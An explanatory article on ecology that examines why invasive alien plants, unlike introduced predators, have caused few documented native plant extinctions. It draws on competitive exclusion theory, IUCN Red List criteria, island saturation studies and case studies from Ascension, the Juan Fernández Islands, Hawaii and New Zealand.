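# Why competitor and plant invasions have caused few documented extinctions

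## Competition, predation and what counts as an extinction

Invasive alien species, which people have brought to a region and which then spread there, have played a key role in 60% of global plant and animal extinctions, according to the *Media Release* (2023) for an assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). That percentage combines every kind of harm, including predation, disease and competition, but some kinds have caused far more extinctions than others. Introduced predators have wiped out many native animals, especially island birds. Introduced plants, which harm native plants largely by competing with them, are known to have caused few complete extinctions, although people have carried thousands of plant species to islands.

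### Native, alien, naturalized, invasive

A native species is one that reached a place without human help. Wind, sea currents and the feathers of migrating birds all carry seeds, and Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, treat such arrivals as natural events, even recent ones such as the return of plants to the Krakatau islands. An alien species is one that people brought, deliberately or not. Most alien plants fail at some stage after they arrive. Some flower and occasionally set seed, but die out unless people keep bringing more. A naturalized species has populations that sustain themselves without further introductions.

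Plant ecologists and policy makers tend to define "invasive" differently. Richardson and colleagues proposed that the word describe only spread. They count a plant that travels by seed as invasive if it has reproducing offspring more than 100 metres from the parent plants within 50 years; for one that spreads by roots or stems, the threshold is 6 metres in three years. Many of the eucalyptus species planted in Africa and the Americas are naturalized by this test but not invasive. Most plant ecologists follow the scheme, as the ecologist Tim Blackburn has noted. A United States executive order of 1999, however, made economic, environmental or medical harm part of the definition. IPBES also includes harm in its definition, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the 2023 IPBES assessment explains.

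Policy makers define an invasive species as a naturalized species that spreads widely and does harm. That definition suits a discussion of extinction, provided that "harm" does not already mean extinction. A plant can ruin a pasture, dry out a stream bank or thin out a wood without driving any native species extinct. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 50 to 80% of the plants they define as invasive do some harm, and that about 10% change the character of whole ecosystems. They also found that, of 157 publications on introduced plants, most of them about trees and shrubs, 29% used "naturalized" to mean "invasive" and only 23% used it in its conventional sense. Older lists of "naturalized" plants therefore need careful reading.

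Species richness is the number of species in a defined area. It depends heavily on the area's size, and every species adds one to it, however rare or common. A meadow that loses an orchid found nowhere else and gains a dandelion has the same richness as before.

### Two ways to lose a population

Resource competition is the harm that organisms do each other by using the same limited supply, such as light, water or space. Kudzu, for example, is an Asian vine that Americans planted widely in the southeastern United States. Richardson and colleagues class it among the plants that take excessive amounts of light. It climbs over shrubs and young trees and spreads its leaves on top of them. The plants underneath survive for a while, but with less light they make less sugar, so they grow slowly and produce fewer seeds, and their seedlings are in deep shade. The vine kills few of them outright, but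 it lowers the rate at which they replace themselves.

Predation reduces a population by increasing deaths. A stoat that gets into a nest kills the brood, and often the mother, in one night. A bird population can therefore collapse even with plenty of food and space. A predator that lives mainly on common prey, such as rabbits or mice, can also keep killing a rare bird when hardly any are left.

Competition can, in theory, also drive a species extinct. Competitive exclusion is the complete loss of one species from a place because another outcompetes it. The competitive exclusion principle holds that two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled aquatic organism, on a fixed supply of bacteria. Each species did well alone, but when he grew them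 together, one died out. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its usual name in a 1960 article.

The reasoning needs only a little algebra. Let *N* be the number of plants of one species and *R* the amount of the limiting resource left over in the soil. Each plant produces offspring at a rate *b*(*R*), which rises with *R*, and dies at a rate *m*. The population then changes at the rate

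*N* × [*b*(*R*) − *m*]

and holds steady at the one resource level where births equal deaths. Suppose that this level is 10 units for a native plant and 6 for an alien. The native, growing alone, multiplies and draws the resource down until 10 units remain, and there it stops. Now the alien arrives. At 10 units its births still exceed its deaths, so it spreads, and in spreading it pulls the resource below 10. From then on the native loses more plants than it gains. The alien keeps increasing until the level reaches 6, and the native shrinks towards nothing.

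Competitive exclusion depends on conditions that hold in a laboratory tube but may not hold on a hillside: a single limiting resource, a uniform habitat, a steady environment and no new arrivals of the losing species. Exclusion also has no fixed timescale. If a native species' deaths only slightly outnumber its births, it can persist for centuries before dying out, a delay ecologists call an extinction debt.

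Still, the principle gave ecologists good reason to expect heavy losses among plants. Nearly all plants need light, water, space and the same few nutrients, so a large influx of new plant species should include many that are better than some native at getting one of these resources. The New York Times (2008) expressed the same expectation about New Zealand, where 2,069 alien plants have become naturalized, when it wrote that the numbers sounded like "the makings of an ecological disaster".

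### When a species counts as extinct

Most figures on extinction come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). By 2025 its assessors had judged the global status of 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akcakaya 2026). Assessors can list a species as Extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" (IUCN 2012). They may presume this after exhaustive surveys have found no individuals. The surveys must cover known or expected habitat throughout the species' historic range, at the right season and time of day, over a period that fits its life cycle. A separate category, Extinct in the Wild, covers species that survive only in cultivation, in captivity or as naturalized populations well outside their historic range.

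One consequence is that people typically do not document extinctions straight away, as IPBES remarks in its glossary, giving the IUCN standard of proof as an example. IUCN advises that a threatened category may well be justified for a species with a small range that nobody has recorded for a long time, so an extinct species can still be listed as living. For many years IUCN applied a flat 50-year waiting time (Downey and Richardson 2016, *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*), but the waiting time now varies with the species.

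IUCN designed its categories for the whole world, and it warns that a species can be safe globally but critically endangered in one country, or the reverse. A species is globally extinct when its last individual has died, including, for a plant, the last viable seed. It is locally extinct when it has disappeared from one site or region but survives elsewhere. In one New Zealand study that Downey and Richardson discuss, researchers followed a site for 26 years as *Clematis vitalba*, an alien climbing vine, took hold. By the end they could not find 24% of the native plant species again, though none of these losses was a global extinction. They included 37% of the herbaceous species and 21% of the ferns but no tall trees, and populations of at least four threatened species had vanished.

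Downey and Richardson argue that the dispute has wrongly focused on the end of a long decline, in which they identify six thresholds. First, a population begins to shrink because deaths and departures exceed births and arrivals. Second, its last living plant dies, though seeds remain in the soil. Third, those seeds are gone too, and the population is locally extinct. Fourth, no living plant remains in any population, and only buried seeds are left. Fifth, the species has disappeared from the wild, though seeds may survive in a freezer or plants in a botanic garden. Sixth, nothing is left anywhere. They conclude from the evidence that alien plants have pushed many natives over the early thresholds, but that nobody has shown a native plant to have crossed the last one entirely or directly because of an alien plant.

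This concession is more credible because its two authors regard alien plants as a serious threat. Their framework also has a drawback, which is that shrinking populations can recover, so counting them does not predict how many species will go extinct.

### The tally of 2008

In *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008), Dov Sax and Steven Gaines used IUCN records to examine which threats had driven species extinct. As of November 2007, IUCN listed 785 extinctions over the previous 500 years. Most had happened on islands, and land vertebrates (birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians) had lost far more species than plants had, both in number and as a share of each group.

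The records listed at least one cause for 204 of the extinct land vertebrates. Sax and Gaines sorted these causes into predation, competition and other factors, such as habitat destruction and pollution. They defined predation broadly, as any case in which one organism lives at the direct expense of another's body, so it included human hunting and infectious disease as well as killing by carnivores. They then repeated the count for the 100 extinctions to which alien species contributed.

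| Cause in IUCN's records | Land vertebrates with a known or presumed cause (204) | Those in which alien species had a part (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Predation alone | 69 | 31 |
| Predation with other factors | 85 | 67 |
| Competition alone | 0 | 0 |
| Competition with other factors | 18 | 18 |

Predation therefore figured in 98 of the 100 extinctions that involved alien species, and competition in 18. The rows overlap because one extinction can have several causes. The two counts add up to 116, so at least 16 of the 18 species that faced competition also faced a predator, a hunter or a disease. It is hard to say what competition contributed in those cases, or whether the species would have survived it alone. The competition row shows 18 in both columns, so every extinction with competition among its causes also involved an alien species, although the alien may have been the predator and not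 the competitor.

Sax and Gaines acknowledged that these entries are partly guesswork. Several pressures usually act on a dying species at once, and biologists have rarely observed one throughout its decline, so whoever fills in the record has to infer the cause afterwards. Specialists had already been arguing over what the IUCN data could show about invasions. One review from that dispute, quoted by Downey and Richardson, found the general claim that alien species play a widespread role in extinctions "too unspecific to be either accurate or useful". Sax and Gaines responded by looking only at broad patterns in well-studied groups. Their main contrast is large enough to hold even if many entries are wrong, and they report that it also holds if "predation" means only animals eating other animals.

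The record of extinctions is also incomplete. Sax and Gaines compare the 785 recorded cases with a typical estimate, based on tropical deforestation, of 27,000 species lost each year. Nobody knows what caused the unrecorded extinctions. A large bird exterminated by rats or hunters on a small island is probably more likely to be recorded than a small plant that gradually dies out under a thicket. If so, the record overrepresents predation.

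The tally also excludes plants, because Sax and Gaines judged the causes that IUCN gives for plant extinctions too speculative to count. The well-known contrast between predation and competition therefore comes entirely from vertebrates. It applies to plants only by loose analogy, since vertebrates can often move away from a competitor or switch foods and a rooted plant cannot.

Very few plant extinctions of any kind have been documented. New Zealand has lost 38 of its 91 native land birds, but only three of its more than 2,000 native plant species. Sax and Gaines doubt that incomplete knowledge explains the gap, because botanists know New Zealand's flora well and both the historical and fossil records suggest few losses. Meanwhile, alien plants have roughly doubled the number of plant species on oceanic islands. Sax and Gaines called the scarcity of plant extinctions "somewhat of a mystery".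 Critics have asked whether expensive weed control is worth it if alien plants do not drive native species extinct.

Ecologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Natives and aliens may coexist because real landscapes don't meet the conditions of the exclusion principle, or because natives survive in refuges, often marginal habitat where the invader does poorly. An alien plant also seldom covers the whole range of a widespread native. Exclusion may be happening, but too slowly to show after two or three centuries of invasion. Some plants may already be extinct, or nearly so, but not listed as extinct because their seeds remain in the soil and the IUCN requires exhaustive surveys. National and island species totals may hide the damage, rising as naturalized species arrive even while single sites lose natives and distant floras become more alike. Conservation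 workers may also have prevented some extinctions by clearing weeds from around the rarest natives.

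## How naturalized plants doubled island floras, and whether islands are full

The finding that naturalized plants have doubled island floras comes from *Species Invasions Exceed Extinctions on Islands Worldwide* (2002), by the ecologists Dov Sax, Steven Gaines and James Brown. They compared the number of native species that had died out on oceanic islands with the number of alien species that had become naturalized there. They counted land birds separately from vascular plants, a group that includes ferns, conifers and flowering plants but not mosses. Oceanic islands rose from the sea floor and never had a land bridge to a continent. They suit this comparison because the shoreline sets a clear boundary and naturalists have kept lists of the plants and birds on many of them.

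Islands had gained about as many bird species as they had lost, so bird totals had hardly changed. Plant totals had about doubled, because few native species had disappeared and many alien species had naturalized.

People may have exterminated some plant species before botanists arrived, but the three authors found that such unrecorded losses could not undo the result. By a rough calculation, an island with as many naturalized species as surviving natives would need to have lost half its original flora, unrecorded, for its total to have stayed the same.

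In 2008, Sax and Gaines compared islands with mainland areas and found that plant richness had risen by about 104% on oceanic islands, 44% on the Channel Islands, which lie close to the coast of southern California, and 17% in California's counties. The percentage increase on oceanic islands was about six times that in the counties. This agrees with a separate 2019 estimate that islands hold six times more alien plant species per native species than mainland regions do, which Bach, Kreft and colleagues (2022) cite in *Phylogenetic composition of native island floras influences naturalized alien species richness*.

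Part of the gap arises because few plants crossed the ocean to remote islands unaided. These islands therefore have few native species for their size, and any given number of newcomers is a larger percentage increase. But remote islands also tend to have more naturalized species in absolute terms, so their small native floras cannot explain the whole gap.

The number of plant species in New Zealand has risen from about 2,000 to about 4,000, according to Sax, Stachowicz and colleagues in *Ecological and evolutionary insights from species invasions* (2007). The country has recorded the loss of about 0.15% of its native plants, compared with 42% of its native land birds. The number of freshwater fish species in Hawaii has risen even more, by 800%, because the islands gained 40 alien species and lost none of their five native ones.

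### One naturalized plant for every native

Sax and Gaines found that the increase was surprisingly regular, with oceanic islands having close to one naturalized plant species for each native. They plotted the two numbers for each island on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the number by ten, so that an islet with 50 native plants and a country with 2,000 fit on one graph. On this graph, native richness explained 96% of the variation in naturalized richness.

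The match is looser than 96% suggests, because the unexplained 4% is a share of the variance. The typical scatter around the line is the square root of that share, or a fifth of the overall spread. If naturalized totals typically differ from the average island's by a factor of five, up or down, a typical island would still lie above or below the line by a factor of about 1.4. Where the line predicts 500 naturalized species, a total of 360 or 690 would be unremarkable.

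The one-to-one ratio of naturalized to native plant species does not appear to be a limit on how many species an island can hold. Sax and Gaines estimate that islands had on average 0.07 naturalized species for each native in 1860, or one for every 14, and 1.07 in 2000. The ratio had been climbing for 140 years and happened to be near one when they measured it. Nothing in the trend suggests that it would stop there.

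A more ordinary explanation for the correlation is that the same conditions favour both native and alien plants. A large island with mountains, wet and dry coasts and several kinds of soil has suitable sites for many species of both. It probably also has more people, and so more gardens, farms and ports.

Bach and colleagues studied whether the make-up of an island's native flora affects how many alien plants become naturalized there. They compiled the native and naturalized seed plants of 249 islands and accounted for area, ruggedness, climate, distance from the mainland, seaports and economic activity, which they estimated from satellite images of night lights. On remote islands, many native plants descend from a few colonists, so they are close relatives with similar ways of life, which could leave other ways of life open to newcomers. Charles Darwin made a related suggestion in 1859,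 that an alien does better where it has no close relatives to compete with. The opposite is also plausible, since a place that suits one species may also suit its relatives.

Bach and colleagues built an evolutionary tree of 42,135 native island plant species and calculated the average evolutionary distance between pairs of species on each island. They compared that average with those of random sets of the same number of species drawn from the whole tree. Islands whose native species were more closely related than expected by chance had more naturalized species. By one measure, this effect was stronger on small islands, where plants of different species are more likely to meet, but other measures did not all agree. Native richness and remoteness mattered more than relatedness. The native flora seems to influence how many alien species naturalize, but only modestly.

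### Two ways for an island to be full

Ecologists have long assumed that natural communities are "full". Saturation is the state in which an area can gain a species only by losing one, or cannot gain any, and Sax and Gaines treated these as separate possibilities. Let *I* be the number of alien species that people newly bring to an island each year, *p* the share of them that become naturalized, and *E* the number of species, native or naturalized, that die out each year. The island's total then changes each year by

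*I* × *p* − *E*

If competition blocks colonization, *p* falls to zero as the island fills. Ships and nurseries keep bringing in plants, but resident plants already use the light, water and ground, so no newcomer can sustain itself in the wild. If extinction sets the limit instead, newcomers still establish, but *E* rises until it equals *I* × *p*. One species then goes extinct for each one added, so the total stays the same while the mix of species changes.

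Sax and Gaines made three forecasts for native plants, based on these two limits. If blocked colonization has brought islands close to their limit, fewer new species should naturalize and most surviving natives should persist. If extinction sets the limit, aliens will keep arriving and replacing natives. New Zealand might then still have 4,000 plant species in the distant future, with far fewer natives among them. If islands are far from both limits, naturalized species will keep accumulating and native extinctions will remain rare.

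The extinction limit would worry conservationists most and is also the hardest to detect. Because of extinction debt, an island could already have more species than it can support in the long run and still be gaining them, with *E* close to zero today and rising later. The rarity of plant extinctions is therefore good evidence that islands haven't yet reached a balance between gains and losses, but it can't show where that balance lies.

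Across islands worldwide, those that lost more native bird species also gained more alien ones, and Sax and colleagues report that the losses explain 78% of the variation in the gains. That is what one would expect if each island had room for a fixed number of bird species and was already full. But on most oceanic islands the native birds died out before most of the alien birds arrived, so competition from the newcomers cannot have caused those losses. The alien birds may have taken the places of species that hunters, rats and cats had wiped out. Or the islands that people settled most heavily may have had more hunting, more rats and more settlers releasing birds from home.

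### What a straight line can show

To see whether plant colonization was slowing, Sax and Gaines used historical records of how many naturalized plants botanists had found on individual islands at different dates. On many islands the number had risen in a straight line, without the leveling off one would expect if the islands were filling up.

The lists count only the species that succeeded. A straight line on the graph means that *I* × *p*, the number of species introduced each year times the fraction that naturalize, has stayed about the same, but the records contain no figure for *I*. An island might gain three naturalized species a year in both the 1880s and the 1980s. In the 1880s, settlers might have brought in 20 new species a year, of which 15% naturalized. In the 1980s, nurseries might have imported 300 a year, of which 1% naturalized. The line would be straight even though a newcomer's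 chance of success had fallen to a fifteenth of what it was. An island could be close to blocking colonization altogether and nobody could tell from the graph.

Introductions almost certainly increased. *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide* (Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) describes how European settlers in the nineteenth century founded acclimatization societies to establish familiar animals and plants abroad. Botanic gardens multiplied around the world, and from 1829 shippers could use the Wardian case, a portable greenhouse that kept plants alive on long voyages. Global trade and gardening expanded further in the twentieth century. With introductions rising, a steady number of naturalizations could well mean that a falling share of them succeeded.

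Even if islands were not filling up, the share of introduced plants that naturalize could fall simply because people were importing different kinds of plants. Early settlers brought pasture grasses and crop weeds, which do well on cleared land, whereas a modern nursery may import orchids that need a heated greenhouse.

The 2008 New York Times article that counted New Zealand's 2,069 naturalized plants also reported that about 22,000 non-native plants were growing there, most of them able to survive only with the care of gardeners and farmers. Roughly one in eleven had therefore naturalized, and about 20,000 others might still do so. A plant may grow in gardens for decades before it escapes, so naturalizations could continue for a long time even if all imports stopped. A count from one point in time does not show whether *p* has been changing, though. Measuring that would require an arrival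 date for every species, including those that people planted once and that died unrecorded. Sax and Gaines listed the supply of seeds and plants, which ecologists call propagule pressure, among the gaps that research needed to fill.

The straightness of the line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the island counts were running totals. A running total never goes down, and an unusual decade barely shows in it. Seebens and colleagues collected the dates of 45,813 first records, covering 16,926 established alien species in 282 countries, islands and other regions. They found that most of the ups and downs in the yearly rates almost disappear when the same records are plotted as running totals.

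The yearly rates support the view that colonization has not stopped. Worldwide, across all kinds of organism, there were about eight first records a year between 1500 and 1800. The rate peaked at 585 in 1996, and 37% of all first records date from 1970 to 2014. For plants, the rate rose steeply in the nineteenth century and stayed high through the twentieth, a pattern that would produce the nearly straight rise Sax and Gaines found on islands. The statistical analysis covers only records up to 2000, because botanists often take years to notice and publish a new arrival, so the latest figures are always too low.

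Seebens and colleagues use "no saturation" in their title to mean that the number of alien species keeps climbing. They had no way to measure how many species a region could hold. They also simulated an island with unlimited room, where plants or animals arrived at random from a mainland that had from 100 to 100,000 species, depending on the run. When the mainland had few species, the island's total soon flattened because nearly every new arrival belonged to a species already there. When it had many, the total kept rising for much longer. A flattening curve therefore doesn't prove that an island is full, because there may just be few new species left to arrive.

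Real islands are probably a long way from that point. Bach and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that at least 3.9% of the world's known vascular plants have naturalized outside their native range. Many of the rest could never grow on a given island, but the supply of untried species is still very large.

Laws can also flatten the curve. New Zealand passed a Biosecurity Act in 1993 under which nobody may import a species that is not on an approved list until officials have fully assessed its risks. Most other countries with comprehensive rules ban named species and let in the rest. Seebens and colleagues found that first records of plants in New Zealand clearly dropped in the 1990s, which they think is probably due to the approved list. The drop is a little surprising because plants usually take a long time to escape from gardens, and slow reporting may account for some of it. A botanist who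 had only the species totals could easily mistake the drop for a sign that New Zealand was running out of room.

### Evidence from the mainland

Mainland floras have gained proportionally fewer species than island floras, but botanists know some mainland floras very well. In *The myth of plant species saturation*, Stohlgren, Barnett and colleagues (2008) considered the same two limits in the United States, and neither seemed to apply. In state, regional and national floras, colonization by alien plants exceeded local extinction by roughly 24 to 1.

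Sax and colleagues put the net gain in plant species in individual American states at around 20%. With 24 gains for every loss, a state with that net gain would have lost, by a rough estimate, a little under 1% of its original number of species.

Stohlgren and colleagues examined a century of records from the Pacific Northwest and found that the counties with the most native species appeared to become increasingly invaded over time. If species-rich places were closer to being full, they should instead be harder to invade. The researchers acknowledge that botanists may have become more alert to alien plants in recent decades, but the increase was consistent at county, state and regional scales over a long period.

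However, the 24-to-1 ratio is biased toward gains. A new species joins a state's list as soon as one botanist finds a self-sustaining population, but a native stays on the list until its last population in the state has gone and people no longer expect to find another. The ratio would therefore be the same even if alien plants had wiped out nine tenths of a native's populations.

The ecologist Susan Harrison published a commentary on the paper. Stohlgren, Flather and colleagues (2008) replied in *Rejoinder to Harrison (2008)* that both sides saw a strong case that invasions had led to few native plant extinctions at county to state scales. They still differed over how far this conclusion applied beyond those scales.

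Sax and colleagues reviewed the best evidence that communities can fill up with species, and it comes from very small patches. On a quarter of a square metre of shoreline rock, barnacle-like animals compete for a place to attach. In grassland plots of less than one square metre, a dense mixture of species makes it harder for others to get in. Even in such plots, adding species generally increased the total number. An island has millions of square metres, and a native that loses its place in one may well grow in the next. Small patches can therefore have limits while the island as a whole still has plenty of room.

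These counts suggest that new plants can still establish on islands and in mainland regions, but they are much less informative about the extinction limit, as Seebens and colleagues acknowledge. Net richness has risen in most regions because first records of aliens have outpaced extinctions. This may mean that regions have room for more species, or the rise may be temporary, with delayed extinctions later reducing the total to a new level with fewer natives and more aliens than before. Seebens and colleagues expect that level to be higher than in the past, and they expect floras in different places to become more alike.

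### The forecast for 2060

Sax and Gaines extended the past trend in a straight line to project that islands would have three naturalized plant species for every two native ones by 2060. The ratio of naturalized to native species rose by 1.00 in the 140 years to 2000, or about 0.007 a year, and another 60 years at that pace would take it from 1.07 to 1.50. The same trend gives a ratio of about 1.26 for 2026, or around 1,260 naturalized species on an island with 1,000 native ones.

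The newest inventories show that alien species are still accumulating, but they are poorly suited to checking that number. The largest, from Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, merges seven databases and lists 37,591 established alien species in 264 regions. Numbers are rising, and often accelerating, in every major group of organisms and every part of the world. The total is more than twice the 16,926 species in the 2017 study, but mostly because the earlier study included only species with a dated first record and the later one also draws on lists without dates, rather than because of new invasions. Seebens and colleagues regard all their figures as minimums and expect additions to every list.

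The 2025 inventory includes figures that come closer to testing the island forecast. The Czech Republic's regularly updated list of alien plants grew from 1,378 species in 2002 to 1,576 in 2022, an increase of 14% in 20 years. The island forecast requires about 13% over the same period. A landlocked country in central Europe is a poor stand-in for an oceanic island, but the comparison suggests that the forecast rate is not unusual.

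Two inventories of the same island can differ by more than the forecast change. Bach and colleagues used two large databases of island plants that overlapped on about 125 islands. For 27 of these islands, the two counts of naturalized species differed by a factor of at least 1.6, while the forecast rise in the ratio, from 1.07 to 1.5, is a factor of only 1.4. The team compared the conflicting lists by hand and chose the longer one except for La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, where they judged a 1996 list of 660 species more realistic. That was reasonable for their purposes, but a jump between the 2000 ratio and their numbers could come entirely from a different way of counting.

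A proper test of the forecast would recount the plant species on the same islands, using the same definition of naturalized. New Zealand may well fall short of the forecast. In 2008 it had about as many naturalized species as native ones, while the trend line for the average island stood at 1.13 naturalized species per native species. New Zealand has also had the strictest import rules of any country since 1993. If its ratio stays near one, those rules may explain that better than a lack of room for more plants.

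## Native plants whose decline or extinction is blamed on invasive plants

To tell whether alien plants drove a particular native plant extinct, one has to look at the records of individual species rather than species counts for whole islands. Downey and Richardson searched the IUCN Red List in 2015 and found five extinct plants with alien plants among the recorded causes.

They knew of no conclusive case of a native lost to alien plants alone, and they explained why one would be unusual. An alien plant can drive a native extinct only if it harms the native throughout its range, for longer than the native's oldest plants and buried seeds can survive. The species most at risk are therefore endemics (species found nowhere else) that occupy a small area on an invaded island.

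### Extinctions listed since 2015

The Red List has grown since that search. In September 2016 Big Island Video News (2016) reported new assessments of 415 of Hawaii's roughly 1,093 endemic plants. IUCN listed 38 as extinct and four as extinct in the wild. The report attributed the destruction of the native flora to pigs, goats, rats, slugs and alien plants together. The number of extinct plants with alien plants among the causes has therefore probably risen well above five. But most of the other species blamed eat native plants, so the Hawaiian entries are weak evidence about the effects of competition.

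The closest thing to a new case is *Diospyros angulata*, which IUCN declared extinct in 2025. Botanists last saw this plant on Mauritius in 1851. According to The Revelator, an environmental news site, the likely causes were logging, grazing, soil erosion and competition from alien plants and animals. Competition is only one of these four causes, and assessors named them more than 170 years after the last sighting. IUCN also declared *Delissea sinuata* extinct, a plant from the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu that nobody has seen since 1937. Alien species have badly degraded its former habitat.

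Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, examined the 981 plants and animals that the Red List classes as extinct or extinct in the wild, and found 84 whose loss they could confidently attribute to alien species alone. Plants made up 9% of the invaders responsible, which works out at seven or eight extinctions. The species lost to them could be snails or insects that lost their native forest, rather than plants, so this result need not contradict Downey and Richardson. Peh and Bird also write that invasive plants are rarely the main recorded cause of an extinction. Since 2016, nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of one plant species driving another extinct.

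### Thirty-nine of 153

Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, found that alien species contributed to 39 of the 153 plant extinctions on the 2017 Red List, or about a quarter. This widely quoted figure covers any organism that people introduced, including goats, insects and the fungi that cause plant diseases, so it is easy to overestimate how many of the extinctions involved invasive plants. One of their examples is the black rat, which has contributed to the extinction of plants as well as birds.

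The 39 plants also include those for which an alien species was only one of several causes. The total of 153 includes plants that are only possibly extinct or that survive in cultivation. Harvesting contributed to about 36 of the losses and agriculture to about 30, so alien species ranked first by only about three plants. That order could easily change depending on how assessors classify threats. IUCN puts livestock farming under agriculture but feral goats under alien species, although livestock and feral goats eat the same seedlings.

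Missing information is a bigger problem. Assessors had listed no cause for 461 of the 935 extinct plants and animals in the analysis. The Red List was also far from complete for plants. Mongabay's *Nearly 600 plant species have gone extinct in last 250 years* (2019) reported a separate global count that included roughly four times as many extinct plants.

### Ascension Island

Ascension, an island in the South Atlantic, has a documented history of both grazing and planting. *Conservation of the endemic vascular flora of Ascension Island* proposed listing four of its ten endemic plants as extinct: the ferns *Anogramma ascensionis* and *Dryopteris ascensionis*, the shrub *Oldenlandia adscensionis* and the grass *Sporobolus durus*. It attributed their loss mainly to introduced species and the ecological changes that followed.

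The New York Botanical Garden's *Ascension Island* attributes the extinction of the shrub and the grass specifically to foreign plants. It links the losses to the planting scheme that the botanist Joseph Hooker, who visited in 1843, and Charles Darwin promoted to make the island greener and wetter.

Grazing animals reached Ascension long before the planters did. In 1752 the Swedish clergyman Peter Osbeck saw scrawny goats there eating an endemic spurge (Catling 2016). Botanists last recorded the shrub and the grass with certainty in 1889, at least 137 years after goats arrived but only 46 years after Hooker's visit. Mexican thorn, which now forms dense thickets in the lowlands, can't have been responsible, because it began to spread only in the 1960s.

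Either grazing by sheep and goats or competition from invasive plants could also explain which endemics survived. Oxford University Herbaria describe most of the remaining endemics as growing in rocky places that sheep cannot reach, which suggests that grazing caused the losses. But crevices with hardly any soil also keep out tall, fast-growing weeds. Kew, the botanic garden in London, identifies three endemics that originally grew only in crevices, and all three survive in fair numbers. Of the four endemic ferns that once carpeted the island's highest ground, one is extinct and two are critically endangered.

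One of the four supposedly extinct species, *Anogramma ascensionis*, was still alive. Searchers found four plants in 2010, and growers at Kew and on Ascension Island raised more than 60 from them, according to the Encyclopedia of Life.

Alien plants may still drive other species extinct. The GB Non-Native Species Secretariat, a British government body, considers guava, prickly pear and several grasses likely to exclude any native plants that survive where these invaders are well established. It adds that sheep, donkeys and rabbits damage native vegetation and spread the invaders' seeds, so removing the weeds alone might not be enough.

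### The Juan Fernández Islands

The evidence for competition is stronger on the Juan Fernández Islands, a Chilean archipelago in the Pacific, but it mostly concerns plants that have not gone extinct. The islands have 144 endemic plants, and the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh lists five as extinct. The garden blames invasive plants, fire and grazing for the damage to the forests.

One of the five, the sandalwood *Santalum fernandezianum*, had valuable timber and was gone by 1913. Logging is a much simpler explanation for its loss than competition. *Robinsonia berteroi*, a member of the daisy family, disappeared in 2004, after invasive shrubs had spread widely. It's a better candidate for extinction by invasive plants, but botanists didn't know its range well. *Nuevas localidades de Robinsonia (Rhetinodendron) berteroi* describes new localities found in a review of pressed plants collected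 between 1988 and 2011. Without a reliable map of the species' range, nobody can say whether the invaders had reached all of it.

*Predicting Future Threats to the Native Vegetation of Robinson Crusoe Island* compares vegetation maps going back to the early twentieth century and links four invasive plants to a significant decrease of endemics in the mountain forests and native shrubland. The most aggressive may be the shrub *Ugni molinae*. It moves into native forest along dry slopes and ridges, and *The Vegetation of Robinson Crusoe Island (Isla Masatierra), Juan Fernandez Archipelago, Chile* reports that it outcompetes the endemics there. Where it has taken over, *Ugni* makes up nearly all of the vegetation, and the main surviving native is a mountain shrub, *Gaultheria racemulosa*.

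Chile's Ministry of the Environment (2008) classed as endangered one plant that grows at only two places, on two of the islands, within about 50 square kilometres. The classification rests partly on a forecast that *Ugni*, bramble and a small tree called maqui will keep taking over the plant's habitat. This is much like the situation Downey and Richardson regard as dangerous, in which invaders spread through a native plant's tiny range.

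### Comparing the losses

Ascension has lost three of its ten endemic plants, the Juan Fernández Islands five of 144, and Hawaii 38 of the 415 that IUCN had assessed by 2016. New Zealand has lost three of its more than 2,000 native plants. Nearly 20% of North America's vascular plants are naturalized aliens, but Peh and Bird cite an older review that found little or no evidence that these aliens had driven any native plant extinct.

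Neither the number of alien plants nor grazing explains the ranking by itself. New Zealand isn't near the top, although alien plants have doubled its flora and settlers brought deer, goats and possums. The size of native plants' ranges probably matters more. A herd of goats or a single thicket can wipe out a plant confined to one ridge on Ascension, while a New Zealand plant may have populations on hundreds of hillsides. The percentages are only roughly comparable. The Hawaiian figure would be 3.5% if none of the unassessed endemics were extinct, and New Zealand's total includes natives that also grow elsewhere.

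### Evidence for the earlier thresholds

A species may cross Downey and Richardson's six thresholds at an uneven pace. A native that can't tolerate shade but has long-lived seeds might lose all its living plants soon after an invasion, then persist as seeds in the soil for decades.

Most of the evidence concerns the first two thresholds, the shrinking of a population and the loss of its last living plants. A population can start to shrink when its plants produce fewer seeds. In American woods invaded by Amur honeysuckle, an Asian shrub, three native perennial herbs survived as well as they did elsewhere but produced fewer seeds.

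Other studies suggest that natives may tolerate an invader until it becomes dense. In Australia, ferns declined once lantana, an ornamental shrub from tropical America, covered about 30% of the ground. Herbs and vines declined only at much higher cover, though still below 80%, and trees and shrubs showed no such threshold. In New Zealand, the creeping plant *Tradescantia fluminensis* had little effect until it formed a mat roughly 19 centimetres deep (about 0.75 cubic metres in a plot of four square metres). Beyond that, the number of native species of every type fell abruptly.

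The New Zealand site that *Clematis vitalba* invaded lost shrubs and vines as well as herbs and ferns. Researchers could not find 24% of the shrub and small tree species or 9% of the vine species again. Every tall tree species survived, but this would be expected even if the vine had stopped every tree seedling from growing, because a mature tree can easily outlive a 26-year study. Small populations also disappear from uninvaded woods over a quarter of a century, so estimating how much of the overall loss the vine caused would require a comparison with a similar wood without it.

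There is less evidence for the third threshold, at which a population's buried seeds are gone too, because researchers seldom sample the soil. In coastal Australia, the soil held seeds of fewer native species in places invaded by the grass *Stenotaphrum secundatum* than in uninvaded places.

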